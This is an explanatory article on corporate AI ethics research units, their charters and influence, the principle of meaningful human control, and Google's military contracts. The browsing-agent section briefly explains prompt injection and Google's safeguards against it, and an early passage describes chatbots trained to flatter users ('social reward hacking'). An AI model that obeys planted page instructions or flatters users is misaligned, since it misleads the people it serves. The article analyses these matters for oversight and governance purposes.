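# Corporate AI ethics research units: purposes, governance and influence on products

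## What these units are and what they were set up to do

A corporate AI ethics research unit, or ethics unit for short, is a standing team inside a technology company that studies the ethical and social effects of the AI the company builds. Its members tend to be philosophers, social scientists and policy specialists, with some engineers. Companies began founding these teams in the mid-2010s, as machine learning moved from research into use in hospitals, courtrooms and search engines. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, launched the best-known unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. Microsoft and Meta (then Facebook) ran teams with somewhat different jobs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hired a single ethics lead in 2025, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a team that studies how people use them.

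These companies gave their ethicists quite different jobs. That matters when judging their influence, because a team hired to write papers should not be expected to hold back a launch.

### Ethics units and the bodies around them

People use "ethics team" loosely, for at least five arrangements:

- An ethics unit does research. When Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, introduced the team they were to lead, they called it a "research unit" that would complement DeepMind's science.
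- A review body judges particular projects or launches against company rules. At Google DeepMind (DeepMind's name since it merged with Google's Brain team in 2023) this is the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair it together, and it checks research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles.
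- Embedded staff work on ethics inside the team that builds a product. Microsoft moved toward this in October 2022, when it shrank its central ethics team, once 30 strong, to seven. Its corporate vice president of AI told the remaining staff that the company was putting "more of the energy within the individual product teams", as Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* recounts.
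- A safety team tests models for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. At Google DeepMind a group of about 90 people tested for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.
- An outside advisory board consists of people the company does not employ. DeepMind's health division had a panel of Independent Reviewers, who published their first open annual report in 2017, as DeepMind's year-end review *2017* (2017) records.

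Real teams straddle these lines. The 90 people who tested Google's models for weapons risks also studied the psychological effects of chatbots on their users, which is ethics-unit work by any definition. (In August 2026 Google was preparing to move the whole group into its global affairs division, as DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported.)

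Each body can act at different stages in turning a model into a product. A company first decides what to build and for whom. Engineers collect data and train a base model on it, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Testers measure what it can do and where it fails. In a launch review, reviewers compare the results with company rules, and someone senior approves the release. The product team then builds the model into an app or sells access to it, monitors it for problems and ships updates. An ethics unit has most to offer early, while people are still deciding how the model should behave, and again after release, when there are real users to study. A safety team works mostly between training and release. A review body acts when a project starts or when it comes up for launch. Embedded staff can step in at whatever stage their product team has reached, and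 outside advisers see what the company chooses to show them.

### Five levels of influence

Being in the right place doesn't guarantee an effect, so it helps to have a scale. Take a chatbot that flatters its users because its makers trained it to please them. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who has worked at DeepMind since 2017, calls this failure "social reward hacking", according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. An ethics unit that worries about flattery could have any of five levels of influence:

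1. It informs. Engineers read its paper on flattery and build the chatbot as planned.
2. It gets a measure adopted. Engineers run its flattery test on every new version.
3. It gets a mitigation made. Engineers retrain the model so that it flatters less.
4. It narrows or delays a launch. The company keeps the chatbot away from teenagers, or ships it two months late.
5. It stops the launch. The company shelves the chatbot.

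A company can track flattery for years and publish the scores without changing the model to reduce it. Gabriel's work reportedly contributed to one mitigation. TNW, summarising a Guardian profile, credits him in part for Google's practice of training its models not to pretend to be people. Such credit is usually partial at most, since a product team may have had its own reasons for the same change.

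A unit has stop authority if it can delay or block a launch without the product team's consent. A unit with no formal power can still delay or stop a launch by persuading an executive who has that power, but this does not count as stop authority.

### The charter of DeepMind Ethics & Society

The nearest thing to a public charter for DeepMind's unit is the launch post of 3 October 2017, in which Legassick and Harding gave the unit two aims. The first was "to help technologists put ethics into practice", which would succeed if an engineer at DeepMind built something differently. The second was to help society anticipate and steer the effects of AI so that everyone benefits. Success there would show up in legislation, public debate or what universities choose to study, and would not require any change to DeepMind's products.

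Both aims rested on the premise that all AI applications should serve socially beneficial purposes and stay under "meaningful human control", so that people, and not only machines, direct and answer for what a system does. Legassick and Harding treated the practical meaning of this premise as an open question that called for "rigorous scientific inquiry", not as a rule for the unit to enforce.

The other tasks in the post are also research tasks. The unit would study AI's real-world effects, conduct and fund interdisciplinary research, and help design "collective responses" to what it found. Legassick and Harding gave it no stop authority and no place in a launch review, and they did not say what would happen if product staff disagreed with a finding. They also left out the reporting line, the chain of managers the unit would answer to. These gaps don't prove that the unit lacked such powers,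 since a company can grant powers internally without advertising them. But The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017) reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel to the staff building DeepMind's products and would not help build them, which fits the narrow reading. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) expected the unit to go further and produce ethical guidelines for DeepMind's own work, though somebody else would have had to apply them.

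DeepMind also published five principles for the unit. In the wording of Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit*, they were social benefit; rigorous and evidence-based research; being transparent and open; being diverse and interdisciplinary; and being collaborative and inclusive. Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* spelled out what DeepMind meant by them:

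- Social benefit meant studying how AI could improve lives and make societies fairer, including how racial bias gets into systems that courts use.
- Rigour meant submitting papers to peer review.
- Transparency meant disclosing how DeepMind funded research, and not using grants to sway the researchers who received them.
- Diversity meant bringing in experts from outside technical fields.
- Inclusiveness meant keeping up a conversation with the public.

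Apart from social benefit, these are promises about how researchers would behave. They are good promises, and the one about grants addresses a real worry about corporate money in universities. But a product team at DeepMind could have released something harmful without breaking any of the four.

The research themes covered most of the concerns people had about AI in 2017: privacy and fairness, economic impact, governance and accountability, unintended consequences, and the morals and values of AI systems. Legassick and Harding cited Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's research on AI's broader consequences for social systems as examples of work in the field. Neither concerned a DeepMind product, and the company had few to study. The practical uses DeepMind listed that year included Streams, an app that sends patient alerts to hospital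 clinicians, and new synthetic voices for Google Assistant.

According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), the unit opened with eight full-time staff after 18 months of preparation, planned to grow to about 25 within a year, and promised its first papers for early 2018. Both leaders came from policy work, which suited the unit's outward aim at least as well as its inward one. Verity Harding had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, and then worked on policy for Google in Europe and for DeepMind. Sean Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy.

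Six unpaid outside Fellows advised them. Gizmodo Australia named the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and Christiana Figueres, who led a climate initiative called Mission 2020. DeepMind's year-end review adds the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the researcher James Manyika. DeepMind asked the Fellows for "oversight, critical feedback and guidance", as quoted in Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2023), a post evidently written in the days after the launch despite the later date on its web page. Their oversight applied to the unit's research strategy and work programme, and they had no brief to oversee DeepMind itself.

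### What became of the unit after 2018

The unit faded out under that name, and its work carried on under others. An undated later page, DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, still presents Ethics & Society as active. By then the unit had backed public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics with the Royal Society and the RSA, and had given unrestricted grants to several universities. DeepMind also now described the unit's internal work differently, saying that its purpose was "to guide the responsible development and deployment of AI" and that its ethicists and policy researchers worked closely with the AI research team. That is closer than working in parallel, although they were working with researchers and not product staff. A recruitment notice, DeepMind's *Ethics Research Scientist*, described an ethics team that supported "training and review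 processes", which would have put ethics researchers in touch with the company's review body.

Biographies of the people involved suggest how the unit was split up. *Verity Harding* (Jesus College, Cambridge) describes Harding as the founder of DeepMind's "Policy and Partnerships" team and explains that team's purpose in nearly the same words as the 2017 launch post. *Verity Harding* (Bennett School of Public Policy) credits her with co-founding three teams: policy, ethics and socio-technical. *William Isaac* (Social Science Research Council) places Isaac, who studies the societal impact and governance of new technology, on an "Ethics and Society Team", while *Iason Gabriel* (MINT Lab) places Gabriel on an "Ethics Research Team" at Google DeepMind. Most likely, a policy team took over the outward aim and an ethics research team took over the inward one. *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (Civic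 Tech Field Guide, 2022), a directory of such projects, lists the original unit as "put to rest" and links to a copy of its web page from August 2019. It is unclear whether the unit ever reached 25 people.

DeepMind's commitments moved from the unit to the company in September 2022, when DeepMind (2022) set out Operating Principles for all its work and added that written principles were "only part of the puzzle". After the merger of April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) gave the combined laboratory the job of creating new AI products "across Google and Alphabet", Google's parent company. The ethics researchers now worked in an organisation whose models went straight into Google's business, so they had far more to influence and faced far more commercial pressure against that influence. Gabriel and his team have since produced a 267-page report on AI agents, which treats alignment (getting a system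 to act on the right values) as a relationship among the AI, its user, its developer and society.

The outward aim has also returned in the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind opened in 2026. The institute publishes essays on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Subjects so far include economic policy and why developers should keep a model's written reasoning readable. Its founders argue that society urgently needs "interdisciplinary thinking" about what AGI implies for humanity, much like the case made in the 2017 post. James Manyika, one of the three people who introduced the institute, was an independent Fellow of Ethics & Society in 2017 and has since become a senior Google executive.

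### Stated purposes at other companies

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had the most practical brief of the group. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, but product staff often could not tell how to apply them to what they were building. A former member said the team's job was to show them how and "to create rules in areas where there were none". Popular Science reported that, toward the end, the team was identifying risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's technology into its products. Compared with DeepMind's charter, this brief reflects almost entirely the inward aim. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023 and kept the Office of Responsible AI.

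Meta's Responsible Innovation team also worked internally, and its remit ran well beyond AI. Margaret Stewart, the vice president who founded it in 2018, wrote that it existed to help Facebook's teams "proactively surface and address potential harms to society" in everything the company built. When Meta disbanded the team, Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that its roughly two dozen engineers and ethics specialists had consulted users, academics and outside privacy experts about new products and changes to old ones. The commitment to "address" harms goes further than anything in DeepMind's charter because it includes mitigating them, at least on paper, though the team still depended on Facebook's other teams to agree.

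OpenAI never had a standing ethics team. Its AI ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, joined in August 2025 after six years at Meta and left in July 2026. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that her work centred on ethical approaches to model development, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had no replacement. OpenAI said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams build it into the models. Bakalar had similarly argued at a conference that no one person should serve as "the moral centre of an AI developer", but her argument supports having others take on ethical work alongside a specialist, whereas OpenAI was explaining why it could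 manage without one.

OpenAI also created a related group, the mission alignment team, in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. OpenAI had already moved the team's seven members to other teams when Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported this.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team mainly measures how people use Claude, including the kinds of work they give it and the values it expresses in conversation, and publishes the results. In March 2026 Anthropic announced a successor, the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark. The institute was to combine the Societal Impacts researchers with the company's economists and its Frontier Red Team, a safety team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

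The companies agree that their ethicists should study harm but differ on how closely they should work with product teams. Microsoft and Meta put them close to designers, OpenAI's lead worked on how the company develops its models, and DeepMind in 2017 kept its researchers at some distance from product staff. None of these statements of purpose gives the ethicists authority to stop a product.

### Why companies founded them

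Founders usually say they set up these units out of conscience. "Technologists must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work", Legassick and Harding wrote, and there's no reason to doubt that they meant it. Harding went on to work on AI policy at Cambridge, and Gabriel has stayed at DeepMind for nine years. But we can infer little from the staff's sincerity about why executives approved the budget.

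At Meta, Stewart argued that looking for harms while designing a product improves its quality, because the company can fix the harms before they reach users. Helen King of Google DeepMind has compared the work to that of a knife maker, who can't control what buyers do with the knife but can cover the blade and warn them. The day after DeepMind launched its unit, SiliconANGLE argued that an in-house team could steer the company away from misusing its technology, and that the team's research might also help Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars.

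Recruitment is the least documented of the usual motives. The reasoning is that good AI researchers can choose their employer, and some will prefer one that visibly takes ethics seriously. Competition for staff was fierce. VentureBeat noted in its article on the unit that DeepMind's wage bill had risen from £54 million to £164 million between 2015 and 2016. But neither the article nor the launch post links the unit to hiring.

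Journalists in 2017 mostly explained DeepMind's new ethics unit as an effort to gain public trust. The wire report *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) presented it as an attempt to calm fears that AI might escape human control. Others saw it as a response to a controversy over patient data. In 2015 DeepMind had made a deal with three London hospitals that gave it medical data on 1.6 million patients. Britain's data regulator ruled in 2017 that the arrangement was unlawful because nobody had properly told the patients. SiliconANGLE mentioned the controversy in its headline, and TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* said the announcement would partly repair the damage to the company's image.

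The timing only partly supports this. If AI Business is right about the 18 months of preparation, work on the unit began around April 2016, more than a year before the ruling. The ruling therefore can't have prompted the unit, though the criticism, which also dates from 2016, could have spurred it on. DeepMind also had Independent Reviewers to examine its health work, which was a more specific answer to the health problem. And it would hardly have needed a research programme on the economics of automation if it only wanted to repair its record on patient data. The controversy probably explains the unit's reception better than its creation. DeepMind's continued refusal to say who sat on the ethics board that Google had promised in 2014 didn't help that reception.

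Critics stress regulation as the motive. Part of this is practical, since companies need people who understand upcoming rules, and the Financial Times observes that ethicists' roles "can bleed into product development and regulatory work". A less flattering explanation is that a company with its own ethicists can tell legislators it is already dealing with the issue. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics did not accuse DeepMind of this and expected its unit to be an important source of knowledge, but argued that a team inside DeepMind, itself part of Google, could not have the independence that public confidence requires. Silicon Republic reported that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch asked how a company could stay impartial while paying for research into the ethics of a technology it meant to profit from.

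Ethics washing is the charge that a company's ethics work serves its reputation or wards off regulation without changing its conduct. The charge is partly about purpose, so anyone who makes it needs some evidence of what executives wanted or what the company gained. Ethics washing differs from decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and what it does. Decoupling can happen without bad faith, for example when sincere people work in a well-funded unit that no product team has to listen to. DeepMind's 2017 arrangement ran that risk from the start.

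Moving ethicists closer to the product lowers the risk of decoupling, but it can also make them less critical. In an essay that The Philosopher introduced in *Your Sunday Read* (2026), H. Mustafa Akyol argues that institutional pressure turns critical thinkers into "hinkers", people who apply a framework and no longer ask whether it is legitimate. On that view, an ethicist who runs every audit on time may affect a product more than any research unit did, but may have stopped asking whether the company should build it.

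## Meaningful human control: the principle and what it requires

The phrase "meaningful human control", which DeepMind adopted as its premise, comes from a dispute about weapons. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive required designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes it as arguably the first official reference to human control.

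A British campaign group, Article 36, wanted something stricter. British ministers had promised Parliament that people would always control the operation of weapons. But the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine note of 2011 said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the evidence of its sensors alone, and that this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, so a promise of mere "human control" rules out nothing. The group proposed three minimum requirements for control to be meaningful:

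- Information: the operator and the planners know the target area, why an object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

These requirements applied to each individual attack. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

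### From individual attacks to all AI applications

The idea lost some of its precision soon after governments took it up in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were using the phrase without the words "individual attacks". Different speakers might mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions.

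Diplomats have since changed the wording too. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the campaigners' one. In November 2026 the convention's 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The experts have two more years to write a text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

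Legassick and Harding went much further in October 2017 by applying the principle to "all AI applications". Four months later, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wrote that the notion had so far featured almost exclusively in debates about weapons. It isn't obvious how to apply it to other systems. A system that ranks search results makes an enormous number of small decisions, with no single moment, like the start of an attack, at which a person could take a positive step. Applying the principle to such a system requires a more general account of control.

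### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of the principle. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process by which she decides responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to run into the street and help a stranger, yet stay indoors because her phobia prevents her from acting on those reasons. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turns the two conditions into requirements for the machine and the people around it, both of which are necessary for meaningful human control.

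The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", in a way that people can demonstrate and verify. The requirement applies however many layers of software or hardware lie between a person and the system's effects.

What counts as responsive is a matter of what would happen if things were different, an idea they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Take a targeting system that reports whether children are present. It tracks that fact if two statements are true:

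- If children were present, the system would report them.
- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

It must also track the commander's reasons. If her moral reasons for attacking changed, the system's behaviour would have to change with them.

Good results alone don't establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error. Someone later discovered that it relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

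The tracing condition concerns people. Somewhere among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one person who meets both parts of a test:

- (a) She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- (b) She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justly hold her to account for those effects because of her role.

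The same person has to satisfy both (a) and (b). Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone has acted in good faith. An AI company could be in the same position if its ethics researchers understood a product's harms but had no say in its release, while the executive who approved it had never read their work.

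Two limits of the account matter for companies. First, meaningful human control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime has the weapon under control in this sense, which is why she is guilty. Second, the definition does not specify whose reasons a system should track. They could be the user's, the designer's or the legislator's, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a product meets it.

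### How this differs from a human in the loop

A system has a "human in the loop" if it needs a person's decision before it can act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this isn't enough for meaningful control. The person may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process. She may also have too little information, too few options or too little time to react.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubt that a person in the loop is always necessary. Some scholars insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another, Roorda, replied that commanders keep control if they follow proper targeting procedures when they choose to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that people can exercise control from a distance, but not that today's procedures would ensure it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor,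 on what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous drone. She would have to know, for example, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off at once, and requiring her to know this doesn't ensure that she will.

By the same reasoning, a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under such control if planners gave it a separate lane.

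### Four properties that engineers can design for

The tracking and tracing conditions give engineers little guidance on what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), written by a Delft group that included van den Hoven, proposes four properties of systems that meet both conditions. One of its running examples is software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

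1. The system has an explicit moral domain, and the AI stays inside it. Carmakers already define the roads and conditions in which automated driving works. The group would add the uses to which people ought to put a system, just as a hammer can injure someone but should only drive nails. For the hiring software, the relevant reasons might include less discrimination and the applicants' say in how they present themselves.
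2. People and AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. If a driver believes the car is steering while the car's software assigns the steering to the driver, nobody is steering. In hiring, the applicants, the employer and the software need to work with the same meaning of "competence".
3. People have the ability and authority that their responsibility calls for. The group writes this as an ordering: ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it.
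4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to human decisions. Going forward, anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system knows at the time that she is responsible for it. Going backward, anyone who looks into an outcome can readily find the human decisions that led to it. This means keeping logs of choices about design, use and policy, and the group accepts that it is stricter than the original tracing condition.

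The moral domain is the property an ethics unit can most obviously work on, since the group recommends defining it through case reviews, interviews and workshops. Its members concede that the domain's boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morals. They also say that people must be free to conclude that AI has no acceptable use in some settings.

The properties came from structured brainstorming, and experimental work is at an early stage. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, combines drivers' reports of their sense of control in partly automated cars with measurements of their behaviour.

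### A browsing agent that asks before it pays

Google's Chrome browser now has an agent that carries out multi-step tasks on the web. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the agent must get a person's confirmation before taking sensitive actions, including making payments and purchases, posting on social media and using credentials such as passwords.

A user whose father is about to have an operation might ask the agent to book a hotel room near the hospital. She tells it that the date may change, so she needs a room she can cancel. The agent compares hotels, fills in the forms and stops at the payment page to ask for her approval.

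Whether the agent tracks her reasons depends on what it would have done if they had been different. Suppose it took the first room on the first site, and that room happened to allow cancellation. She got what she wanted, but the agent would have picked the same room for someone who only cared about price. Like the wolf classifier, it reached the right result without tracking the relevant reasons.

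Confirmation helps here. If she sees that the room is non-refundable and refuses, she and the agent together have responded to her reasons, even though the agent alone had not. She can also refuse at the last moment before the booking costs her money. Confirmation is roughly what Article 36 meant by requiring a positive action.

But the same test applies to her. If she has approved forty correct purchases, she may approve the forty-first without reading it. She would then have clicked "yes" whether or not the room allowed cancellation. Her approval, like that of the manager who signs off every hiring recommendation, would no longer depend on her reasons, so it would add nothing to tracking.

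Even a careful user may not know which rooms the agent passed over, or whether somebody planted instructions in a web page to mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection. Google has other safeguards against such attacks. One program checks each page for planted instructions, another restricts the agent to data relevant to the task, and a second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, blocks actions that don't fit what the user asked for. These safeguards probably do more for tracking than a tired user can, but they can't satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person.

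The tracing condition requires a person who both knows how the agent fails and accepts responsibility for those failures. The user knows that the purchase is hers, but she can hardly know how often the agent misreads cancellation terms. Google's engineers are far better placed to know, but if they think that responsibility passes to her when she clicks "confirm", nobody may meet both requirements, as with the programmers and the commanders. If a manager at Google meets both, the condition holds whatever the user understands, even though the confirmation box looks the same.

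*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why more confirmation boxes would not fix this. It distinguishes proximal reasons, which concern the next action, from distal reasons, the broader plans and values behind it. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its owner's preference for getting home safely rather than quickly. An agent that acts over many steps can go wrong in the same way. Asking the user about each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing its overall record afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms.

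Baum and colleagues suggest that the user set a "normative agenda" before the agent starts: rules, limits, values and when it must stop and ask. She then inspects what it did and revises the agenda for next time. For the hotel, she might set a maximum price and rule out any room she can't cancel. Google's list of sensitive actions is a small agenda of this kind, but Google wrote it, and it is the same for everyone. A personal agenda could also fail, because users may specify it badly, the agent may misinterpret or break it, and people may miss the problem in the logs.

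### Objections to the principle

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that the concept is vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their account because policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Four years later, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) still had to resolve an ambiguity in the concept. Critics suspect that governments and companies like the phrase because it commits them to little.

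Supporters reply that the content matters more than the label. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) accepted either wording for the UN text. The organisation was worried because drafters had deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. The draft that the International Committee of the Red Cross discussed that August contained similar requirements. The ICRC (2026) also welcomed specific measures on how people should exercise judgement and control.

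This reply works when somebody has written the content down and outsiders can check it. DeepMind's premise had no such content in 2017.

Another objection is that people defer to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite work suggesting that people who rely on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the results. Baum and colleagues add that supervisors' attention drifts and that they get used to anomalies. One remedy is better design, such as a car that calls the driver's attention back or switches to a safe mode. The other is to have people do their part before the system acts and after it has finished, when they have time to think. That answers much of the objection to live supervision, but it doesn't help if someone approves the plan as carelessly as she would have approved each step.

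The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that the person nearest the machine can become a "moral crumple zone." Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over. The user who approved the wrong hotel is a mild example.

In theory, the principle forbids using people as scapegoats. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say so outright, and they hold that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who by default defer to a collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. If the pilot could not have done better, responsibility may lie with the designers or the people who maintained the aircraft. But the company that designs a confirmation box usually also writes the terms of use, and it has a strong incentive to place responsibility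 on the user.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. If people can't catch a system's mistakes, the rule gives false reassurance and makes a poor system look acceptable. Baum and colleagues treat a similar "illusion of control" as a risk of their own proposal. The best reply is to adopt Green's remedy of requiring an institution to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. For the browsing agent, Google could plant wrong purchases in a trial and publish how many users refused them. If most users approved them, the confirmation box would not count as oversight.

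### Google's promises about weapons

Google has changed its commitments on military AI several times, mostly in public. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Staff protested, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). Google then published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons and promised appropriate human direction and control.

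In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and dropped the weapons pledge, but kept a commitment to appropriate human oversight. Google said the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

The revision made the promise much harder to check. Anyone can see whether a company has agreed to build a weapon, but an outsider can't judge whether oversight is "appropriate" without knowing how the customer uses the system and what standard the company has in mind.

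One example of that difficulty is the contract Google amended in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Roughly 600 employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract bars the use of the models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that legal experts considered the safety clauses non-binding and that Google had agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI had kept full control of its safety measures in its deal.

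The contract does not necessarily breach DeepMind's 2017 premise, because a well-informed military commander who answers for each attack could satisfy both tracking and tracing. But Google has given up the means of ensuring that there is such a commander. Its engineers know how Gemini fails, the officers know what they are using it for, and the contract as reported does not ensure that any one person knows both. Someone pressing a button when a computer prompts them could satisfy a clause about "human oversight", though Article 36 rejected that as insufficient in 2015.

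### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's Pentagon contract contained prohibitions, and a dispute followed over autonomous weapons, among other uses. When the company refused to remove the prohibitions, the Trump administration declared it a supply chain risk to national security and blacklisted it in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

Anthropic was already doing military work, and the dispute was over the terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Still, Anthropic is the clearest case here of a company bearing serious consequences to keep a limit of this kind.

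Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, covers how models behave, not who may buy them. As THE Journal reported that month, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules. These requirements are more specific than "appropriate oversight", and testers could check them. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a model that always accepts shutdown may still be used by someone who doesn't understand it.

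### Whether ethics units had a part in these decisions

There is one documented case of ethics work affecting a military project. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* and The Next Web both describe the withdrawal, relying on the same Bloomberg report. This would rank at the highest level on the scale of influence, where a project is stopped. However, the credit seems to belong to a review body rather than an ethics unit, and the review may not have been the only reason for the decision.

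No ethics unit has a documented role in the other decisions. James Manyika, a former Fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society, announced the 2025 revision of the principles with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but did so as a Google executive.

Resistance to the Pentagon deal came from individual staff. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop it by lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writing to the chief executive. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says that senior managers insisted Google would not cave in, that nobody evaluated the framework he had proposed, and that Hassabis maintained after the signing that the AI principles "haven't changed". In October a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

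The Next Web interprets Google's two decisions as drawing a line between building particular weapons, which Google declined to do, and selling general access to its models, which Google agreed to do. It adds that the distinction may mean little on classified networks. An internal review can examine a drone contest because the use is known in advance. Under a contract for any lawful purpose, the customer chooses the uses later, and Google has no veto over them.

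## Where a unit sits in the company and who oversees it

Ethics staff can influence a contract or a model only if they hear about it in time and someone is obliged to consider their views. Both conditions depend on the unit's reporting line, its budget, its access to models and plans, the protection its staff have when they object, and any outside oversight.

### What gives a unit standing

An ethicist who suspects that a chatbot flatters lonely teenagers will face different constraints depending on whom she reports to. If she reports to the head of the product, she will hear about plans early, but her boss has a launch date to meet. A chief lawyer cares less about the date but may care only about harms that could end in court. A head of public policy has to persuade legislators that the company's products are sound, which is harder if his own staff keep finding problems. A research director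 will probably let her investigate freely but may have no say over the product.

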